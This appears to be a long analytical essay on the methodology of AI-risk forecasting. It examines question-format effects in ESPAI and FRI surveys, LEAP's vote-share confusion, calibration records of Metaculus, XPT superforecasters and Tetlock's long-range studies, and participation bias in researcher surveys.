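ESPAI's answers about dates depend on the question's format, even when the event is the same. Among respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the aggregate was 17 years away. Among those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the aggregate reached 50% after 34 years. One possible reason is that a sceptic can enter a low probability for every fixed year, but has to name some date when asked for the year of a 90% chance. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

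FRI found a far larger effect in a survey of college graduates published in 2023. When FRI asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. In the other version, respondents first saw the odds of some rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

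The pooling rule can't explain this difference, because the median is essentially the same whether an analyst converts the answers before or after taking it. FRI changed both the answer format and the information respondents saw, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. The "1 in X" format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, but with whole numbers it can't express anything between 50% and 100%. The examples may have had a separate effect, since people who see a list of rare events may be inclined to treat extinction as another one.

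*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone with a given level of worry might therefore state a higher probability as a percentage than as a frequency. This could explain the direction of the effect, but it seems unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

Grace disputes the suggestion that ESPAI respondents who answer 5% really mean a tiny probability. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain this way. She knew of only one observation of the effect, and she points out that the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

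This is a good reply to the idea that people round up from a tiny number, but it is weaker against the possibility that they had no number in mind and based their answer on the scale. They may have chosen 5% just to mean "low" on a scale from 0 to 100.

Grace also argues that if reminders of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longer about AI should give lower numbers. In ESPAI, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. But people who were already worried are more likely to have kept thinking about the subject, so we can't tell from this comparison how reflection changes an individual's estimate.

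Neither version of the FRI question seems to have captured a settled belief. Someone confident of a 5% risk could have written "1 in 20", yet at least half of the "1 in X" answers were around 1 in 15 million or lower. This is a strong reason to distrust public estimates of very small risks in either format. It matters less for practised forecasters. The median among the XPT superforecasters was 0.38%, so many of them were willing to go below 1%. AI researchers may fall in between. Grace and colleagues think that quantitative training might reduce the effect, and AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group of researchers the "1 in X" version, with and without the examples.

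### A predicted vote share is not a probability

In LEAP's "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose this scenario over a slow or moderate one, but FRI first reported that figure as the chance that the scenario would happen.

The two quantities can be very different. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The average share she expects is

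0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

FRI scored this question by squared error, so a forecaster's best answer is the average share she expects. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% probability, and her forecast for the share has an average of 30% and a median of 15%. She should answer 30%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 15%.

An analyst can work backwards only by knowing what panelists expect of one another. Let s be the predicted share, a the share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share expected to choose it otherwise. The probability of rapid progress is then

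p = (s − b) ÷ (a − b)

If all the experts had 90% and 10% in mind for a and b, their average answer of 23% would imply a 16% chance of rapid progress. With 70% and 20%, it would imply 6%, and with 60% and 0%, it would imply 38%. FRI didn't ask for a and b, so we can't tell from its data which values the experts had in mind.

Critics raised the problem in November 2025. A comment under FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, credits one of them, the pseudonymous writer titotal, with an important part in getting the report and the announcement corrected. FRI had a sensible reason for asking about votes, though it doesn't justify reporting the answer as a probability. Anyone will be able to count the votes in 2030, so FRI can reward accurate predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid".

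The correction also couldn't change how panelists had read the question. At least one later said he had misread it, and others may have unknowingly given their own probability of rapid progress instead of a predicted share. The average could therefore mix the two kinds of answer.

The correction doesn't address the critics' other complaint, that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option. That scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could handle about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and the label "slow" may have made that much progress seem like a minimum. FRI's team replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

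The dispute concerned one of 18 questions in the report, but it affects how readers can use LEAP's estimates of catastrophe. Those estimates are conditional on the pace of progress, so an analyst who wants an overall risk needs the probability of each scenario, and the predicted shares don't provide it. Titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, which nobody could score, and adding separate questions about the panel's votes that FRI could score.

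### Open questions and verbal scales

Some researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In their own survey, run from University College London in mid-2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

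The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, which the paper presents as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team grouped the answers, because an open question lets respondents choose the subject but leaves analysts to decide which answers express the same worry. "Alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) were separate categories. ESPAI's outcome, extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, overlaps with all three categories, which together make up at most 8.4% of the answers. That is still a small minority, but close to the figure for misinformation.

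More importantly, a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other harms are. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction may still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is already happening or because they work on it. So the survey doesn't refute ESPAI's estimates, as Portfolio points out. ESPAI's own results support this. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment in the same survey was 10%.

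O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Researchers can hold that view and still have a substantial fear of disaster. Of the 2023 ESPAI respondents who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The criticism that probability questions hide the diversity of opinion applies mainly to reports that quote only the median. Individual answers vary very widely, and AI Impacts publishes figures for their spread. Open questions are better for finding out which problems researchers have in mind, including ones an organiser would not have thought to list.

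Opinion polls often use words instead of numbers. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, in which 63% called the danger "almost certain" (17%), "significant" (20%) or "moderate" (26%).

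Sampling error alone can't explain the difference between 53% and 63%, since the Politico poll had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. But the difference isn't good evidence that fear grew over those eleven months, because the two questions were worded differently. "Somewhat likely" describes a probability, while "moderate risk" can also reflect how bad the outcome would be. Many people would call a 5% chance of extinction a significant risk, but few would call it likely.

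AI Impacts reduces this ambiguity in some ESPAI questions by defining "unlikely" as 10–40% and "even chance" as 40–60%. The 2023 median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment falls below "unlikely" on that scale. A researcher who gave that answer could honestly agree with both the worried majority in the Politico poll and the unworried minority in the YouGov poll.

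## Calibration when the outcome is decades away

Comparing question formats can reveal that people have no settled estimate, but checking whose estimates are accurate requires outcomes. Outcomes in 2100 will come too late to inform decisions about AI now, so people deciding whether to trust a crowd look at its record on nearer questions. How useful that record is depends on how many outcomes are needed to test calibration, and on whether skill at forecasting the next year carries over to forecasting the end of the century.

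### How many questions a test takes

Suppose a forecaster answers 5% to every question in a series and none of the events happens. If the questions are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the others, her forecasts imply a 0.95ⁿ probability that none of n events happens. That is 60% for ten questions, so ten questions without an event are no reason to doubt her. The probability first falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold for a surprising result, at 59 questions, so by that standard it takes 59 questions without an event to give good reason to think 5% was too high.

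The number grows quickly as the forecast gets smaller. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the probability.

| Forecast given every time | Crowd whose median for AI risk matches it | Uneventful questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ESPAI respondents, 2024 | 29 |
| 5% | ESPAI respondents, 2023 | 59 |
| 3% | XPT experts | 99 |
| 0.38% | XPT superforecasters | 787 |

It takes much less evidence to show that a small forecast is too low. If two of the first seven events happened, there would already be good reason to doubt the forecaster who always says 5%, because her forecasts implied only a 4.4% chance of two or more happening.

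Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe in each of 59 countries, and believes that such a catastrophe would strike all of them or none. She has really made only one forecast, so the probability that all 59 countries avoid catastrophe is 95%. If the outcomes were independent, it would be 4.8%.

### Why extinction offers no such set

A forecast about the twenty-first century can be checked against only one outcome, and splitting it into yearly forecasts adds questions but no evidence. For example, a 5% risk spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.07% a year. Each yearly forecast would resolve within twelve months, but the probability that all 74 years pass without the event is still 95%, the same as in the original forecast.

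Human survival until 2100 would be little evidence of which XPT group was right. Both groups' median forecasts put a high probability on survival, so someone who initially thought the groups equally likely to be right would end the century only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

Humanity's survival through every previous century can't be used to check these forecasts instead. If humanity had died out, nobody would be left to observe it, so people would see the same record of survival even if the risk had been substantial. Those centuries also contained no advanced AI.

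People who trust long-range estimates usually point to the forecasters' records. They argue that accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years carries over to distant ones, so a crowd that has done well on the former can be trusted about 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* similarly presents superforecasters' short-range accuracy as a reason to think they know something about humanity's future.

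### How accurate crowds have been about AI

Metaculus (2023) reviewed its own record on AI after a critic called its performance on yes-or-no questions "near chance". The review covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, and the Metaculus Prediction, since discontinued, had 0.182. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The critic's worse figure of 0.237 came from a small subset of the questions.

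A Brier score of 0.207 is compatible with good calibration. If an event has a true probability p, a forecaster who says p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%. A perfectly calibrated crowd could therefore score about 0.2 because its questions were hard. Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming its Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. But 64 questions are too few to rule out substantial miscalibration.

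Always forecasting 50% is also a weak baseline. If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who knew only that and always said 30% would score 0.21, nearly matching the Community Prediction.

Metaculus did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities. The measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every threshold the answer could fall above or below. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range. This is clear evidence of skill, but mostly at short range. Metaculus averages each score over the life of the question, so the scores include forecasts from the last days before closing, when the answer may have been fairly clear. The questions also covered company funding, legislation and the popularity of research topics, and skill at forecasting those may have little to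 do with skill at forecasting extinction.

ESPAI has a longer record. In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing Python code. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it tried. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023 and judged that ten of the tasks had been achieved, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21.

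Levermore then tested whether other forecasts would have done better. The score would have been 0.27 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31. So the experts had the overall pace about right and some idea of which tasks would come first.

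That idea improved the experts' score only a little, though. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine successes, would have scored 0.216. Levermore's method probably made the experts' score somewhat worse, because he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability they had stated. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, he counted it as 10% when he checked, five and a half years in.

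His verdicts also involved judgement. He was 90% confident that the true number of completed tasks lay between 7 and 15, and Rethink Priorities, the research group that ran the project, notes that the score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two tasks. In some of their largest errors, the experts gave AI an even chance of winning at the video game Angry Birds within four years and of writing good Python code within ten, but by 2023 it could do only the second. They also gave it an even chance of winning the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, within 35 years, by 2051. That date looks very late now that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

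The format of ESPAI's questions also affects how its forecasts score. In 2016, respondents who were asked to name years gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance of an AI-written top-forty song. Respondents who were asked for probabilities over fixed periods gave a median of 27.5% for the same ten years. One format will score better than the other, but the difference doesn't measure how much the respondents knew.

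Forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked such forecasts from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, and the actual results fell in the far tail of their forecast distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

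A more recent crowd predicted benchmark results better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey about the year ahead. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so as a group they expected it sooner than the ESPAI respondents did.

| Quantity | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
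|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
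| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and all five got the direction and rough size of the change right. The forecasts about the wider world were much worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, even though the forecasters expected more of AI than almost anyone. Public concern was less than a third of its median forecast.

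The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to tell us much. The question about chemical, biological and nuclear risks was probably the survey's most relevant to catastrophic risk, and it was the only one of the three where the median forecaster thought a higher rating unlikely. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons.

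Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of intervals that did contain it ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged about 77% over the seven quantities. That average is close to 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration. Each quantity had 111 to 149 intervals and only one outcome, so a single unexpected result could make many intervals miss at once. The survey tested the crowd's intervals on seven outcomes, several of which depend on the same underlying progress.

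LEAP's forecast of software task length will provide another check in January 2027.

### The XPT's near-term questions

The most direct evidence comes from people who forecast both near-term events and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants' forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

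Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
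| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake by the superforecasters about that pace than as four separate mistakes. Treating the results as independent would overstate the error, because the superforecasters' figures would then imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 for all four together. The mistake is still serious here, since the pace of AI progress is a large part of what people disagree about when they estimate AI risk.

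Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

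Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. These results give good reason to prefer either superforecasters or experts to the public on questions like these, but little reason to prefer one of the two groups to the other.

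The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

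The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Success on such questions is a poor reason to trust anyone's forecast of extinction. An algorithm that always predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero, and its record would look excellent unless extinction happened. The trend algorithm can't forecast extinction either, because humanity has never gone extinct and there is no trend to extend.

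To test whether more accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run, the researchers divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Selecting only the best short-run forecasters would therefore not have noticeably changed the estimate of the risk.

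Short-range skill could still be useful at long range, since the most accurate quarter may have had better reasons for the same average estimate. The test is also weak, because a score on 38 related questions contains a lot of luck. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.1, and 169 participants would be too few to distinguish that reliably from zero. But the finding does undermine the common argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more weight than the experts' 3% because superforecasters are better at forecasting. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions, and were less accurate on the ones about AI.

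The 2025 survey produced a similar result. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference was well within chance. One explanation is that people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects general AI within years, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is over how closely benchmarks track real capability, which can't be settled by resolving more questions about benchmark scores.

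A better test will come in 2030, when the next group of XPT questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, though eight years is still much shorter than the 78 years covered by the longest forecasts.

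### Forecasts over ten and twenty-five years

Long-range forecasts that have already resolved would be the most useful evidence of calibration, but surprisingly few are suitable. Luke Muehlhauser looked for them on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes such forecasts about its own grants. His report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that past exercises teach very little.

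Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but gave no standard for reliability. Most forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. Most also lacked a simple baseline to show how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 forecasts, but its scoring was flawed because the analysts treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 document correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the analysts marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

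The best data Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Expert Political Judgment* project collected forecasts from the 1980s onward. Tetlock has said that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser expected a steep decline but found only a modest one. The typical gap between the experts' probabilities and the observed frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

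Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, had horizons of one to six months. Superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. This is encouraging, but questions that stay open for over a year may differ from those that last four months. If the longer questions are easier, they could hide a decline in forecasters' accuracy at longer horizons.

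Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) extended the forecast horizon to 25 years in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change. Forecasters gave the chance of each event within 5, 10 and 25 years.

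Data from Tetlock and colleagues also show how harder questions can look like a loss of skill. By their count, of the events asked about in 42 nuclear forecasting questions, one had happened after 5 years and five had happened after 25. A forecaster who knew those frequencies exactly, but nothing about any country, would have a Brier score of 0.023 at 5 years and 0.105 at 25. Her error would more than quadruple with no change in her knowledge, because more events happen over a longer period and a 12% chance is harder to score well on than a 2% chance. Comparing raw scores across horizons is therefore misleading, and a fair comparison measures forecasters against a baseline for the same horizon.

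On that comparison, specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the baseline by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, even though the baseline used frequencies that nobody could have known beforehand. Their average Brier score over all the periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. They gave higher probabilities to the countries that went nuclear and raised fewer false alarms. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else, though both groups beat the baseline. As forecasts looked further ahead, error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

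Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate pooling method, designed to combine forecasters' different pieces of private information, did best at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse than the simple average at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters have specialised knowledge about the near future, but that their disagreements about the distant future are mostly noise, which averaging removes efficiently.

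The study deserves limited weight. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and gave zero as their answer 65% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. A country's nuclear programme usually leaves years of evidence and can be compared with other countries' programmes, whereas advanced AI has no earlier cases for comparison.

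The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthened. A constant risk of 10% every five years implies 41% over 25 years, but most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more gave a 25-year estimate below what it implied. Someone who estimates AI risk for 2030 and then for 2100 may also stay too close to the first number. The arithmetic applies less strictly to AI, since there is no reason to assume that the annual risk is constant.

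The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, over periods of up to 100 years. These estimates are the closest historical parallel to forecasts of human extinction from AI, because they concern a disaster with no recent precedent and the longest of them runs until 2097.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists, mean | Other forecasters, mean |
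|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record so far. But their estimates for 50 and 100 years are nearly the same as everyone else's, so knowing who was more accurate doesn't narrow the range for 2097. Similarly, accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions didn't separate forecasters with high estimates of extinction risk from those with low ones.

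Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for 100-year forecasts. Their forecasts about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which have since been checked against what happened, were almost unrelated to their forecasts of war. If AI forecasts behave similarly, an estimate for 2100 will reflect a person's broad theory of AI far more than the kind of knowledge that short-term questions can check.

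The specialists' lead also depends on the fact that no nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if one had, the specialists' average Brier score on the war questions worsened from 0.01 to 0.85, while the other forecasters' worsened only from 0.06 to 0.73. The group that gives a disaster the lower probability will score better for as long as the disaster doesn't happen, whether or not its estimate was reasonable. The XPT superforecasters will likewise gain a tiny lead over the experts with every year that humanity survives.

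Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it heavily penalizes confident errors. That would give forecasters a stronger reason to distinguish carefully between 1% and 0.1% on questions about survivable catastrophes, such as LEAP's question about an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

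## Who answers and who does not

A forecaster's record on resolved questions is evidence about that forecaster, but a claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe also covers thousands of researchers who never gave a forecast. If the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, the aggregate will be wrong about the group. This error, called participation bias, can occur even when every individual estimate is carefully considered.

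### Who gets invited, who turns up and who replies

A survey can describe only the group its organisers choose to invite. Even if every author invited to ESPAI 2024 had replied, the results would describe authors at six AI venues, not everyone who works on AI. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 round had left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers from those conferences might well give lower estimates, since some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. It is harder to guess how including more company researchers would change the results.

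Self-selection occurs when people come to a question themselves instead of being invited from a list, as on Metaculus, in a forum poll or at a public lecture. The organiser can count the answers but usually not the people who saw the question and did not answer, so the response rate is often unknown.

Unit non-response means that an invited person doesn't take part at all. It is easier to study than self-selection because the organiser knows who the missing people are and can look them up or ask them again.

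### What a 10% response rate leaves open

The 19,874 invitations to ESPAI 2024 brought 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Of these, 1,489 answered one of the three wordings of the extinction question, and 51% of them put the risk at 10% or more.

Researchers count as "concerned" here if they would give at least 10%. If none of the 90% who didn't reply are concerned, the true share among those invited is 0.10 × 51%, or about 5%. If all of them are, it is 5% + 90%, or about 95%. The answers can't narrow that range without an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

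One simple assumption is that concerned researchers were k times as likely to answer as the others. The odds of being concerned are then k times too high among respondents, so

true odds = observed odds ÷ k

Among respondents, the odds of being concerned are 51 ÷ 49, or 1.04. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the odds among all researchers would be 1.04 ÷ 3, or 0.35, which is a share of 26%. About 20% of concerned researchers would have replied, compared with 7% of the others.

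| Concerned researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to the others | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| 2 times as likely | 34% |
| 3 times as likely | 26% |

The median is even more sensitive to response bias than these shares are. If concerned researchers were just 1.05 times as likely to answer as other researchers, their true share would be under half and the median would be below 10%.

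Differences in who responds also affect comparisons between rounds. The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but across all three wordings the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% over the same period. If concerned researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to that of other researchers, had risen by a factor of 1.2, that alone could account for the increase in this share.

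### Why more answers do not help

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a self-selected sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the group that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of views across the whole group, which is about 0.5 for a yes-or-no view that roughly half the group holds. The correlation between holding the view and answering is ρ, which is zero if concerned and unconcerned researchers are equally likely to answer.

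When f is 10%, the square root is 3. A correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, therefore gives an error of 0.05 × 3 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points, so a survey result of 51% would correspond to a true share of about 44%. In this case, about 12% of concerned researchers replied, compared with about 9% of the others.

Meng also expressed the damage as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen answers that would be as informative as the answers actually held. It is approximately

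f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ²

which is 0.111 ÷ 0.0025, or about 44. By this measure, the 1,489 answers are worth 44 from people chosen at random who all replied. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the correlation would be about 0.19 and the effective sample size would be 3.

The number of answers doesn't appear in either formula. If AI Impacts found ten times as many authors and a tenth of them replied, it would have about 15,000 answers, but they would still be only as accurate as a random sample of 44. The usual margin of error, which covers only sampling error, would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8, so readers would trust the result more even though it was just as wrong.

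The table shows how the response rate matters if 51% of respondents are concerned and the correlation is 0.05.

| Response rate | Example | Possible true share, with no assumptions | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | O'Donovan and colleagues' survey | 2–98% | 12 points | 17 |
| 10% | ESPAI 2024 | 5–95% | 7.5 points | 44 |
| 15% | ESPAI 2023 | 8–93% | 6 points | 71 |
| 60% | Minimum that some medical journals expect | 31–71% | 2 points | 600 |

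O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, but on these assumptions their sample is less informative. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because it holds the correlation fixed. If concerned researchers are 1.35 times as likely as others to answer, the result is about 7.5 percentage points too high whether 4% or 15% of those invited reply. A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that there is one.

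ESPAI's response rate is respectable for a survey of AI researchers. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed authors from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI about an unrelated subject, and 2.84% of those contacted completed the questionnaire. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. These comparisons rebut the charge that AI Impacts ran the survey carelessly, but they don't show whether its respondents are typical.

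### What AI Impacts did and what it found

The most direct way to prevent participation bias is to hide the topic until people have decided whether to take part. AI Impacts described its 2023 survey in the invitation as about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also wrote to each author individually, announced the survey in advance, offered $50 and sent many reminders. In 2022, response rates were 8–9% before the reminders and about 17% after them. Payment and reminders should reduce bias if they bring in people with no particular interest in the subject.

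Some people may still have recognised the organisers and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022 Katja Grace sent invitations under various names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for warning about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response rates. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The MIRI logo could also have attracted some people and put off as many others, leaving the response rate unchanged.

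For the 2023 round, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower participation can't have changed the overall result much. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation would have lowered the survey's estimate of the risk. These checks cover only traits that AI Impacts could look up, so they don't directly test whether researchers' opinions of AI risk affected who took part.

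The strongest check uses answers from people who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them gave a risk of at least 10%, removing them would lower the share of 2023 respondents who did so from about 47% to 41%.

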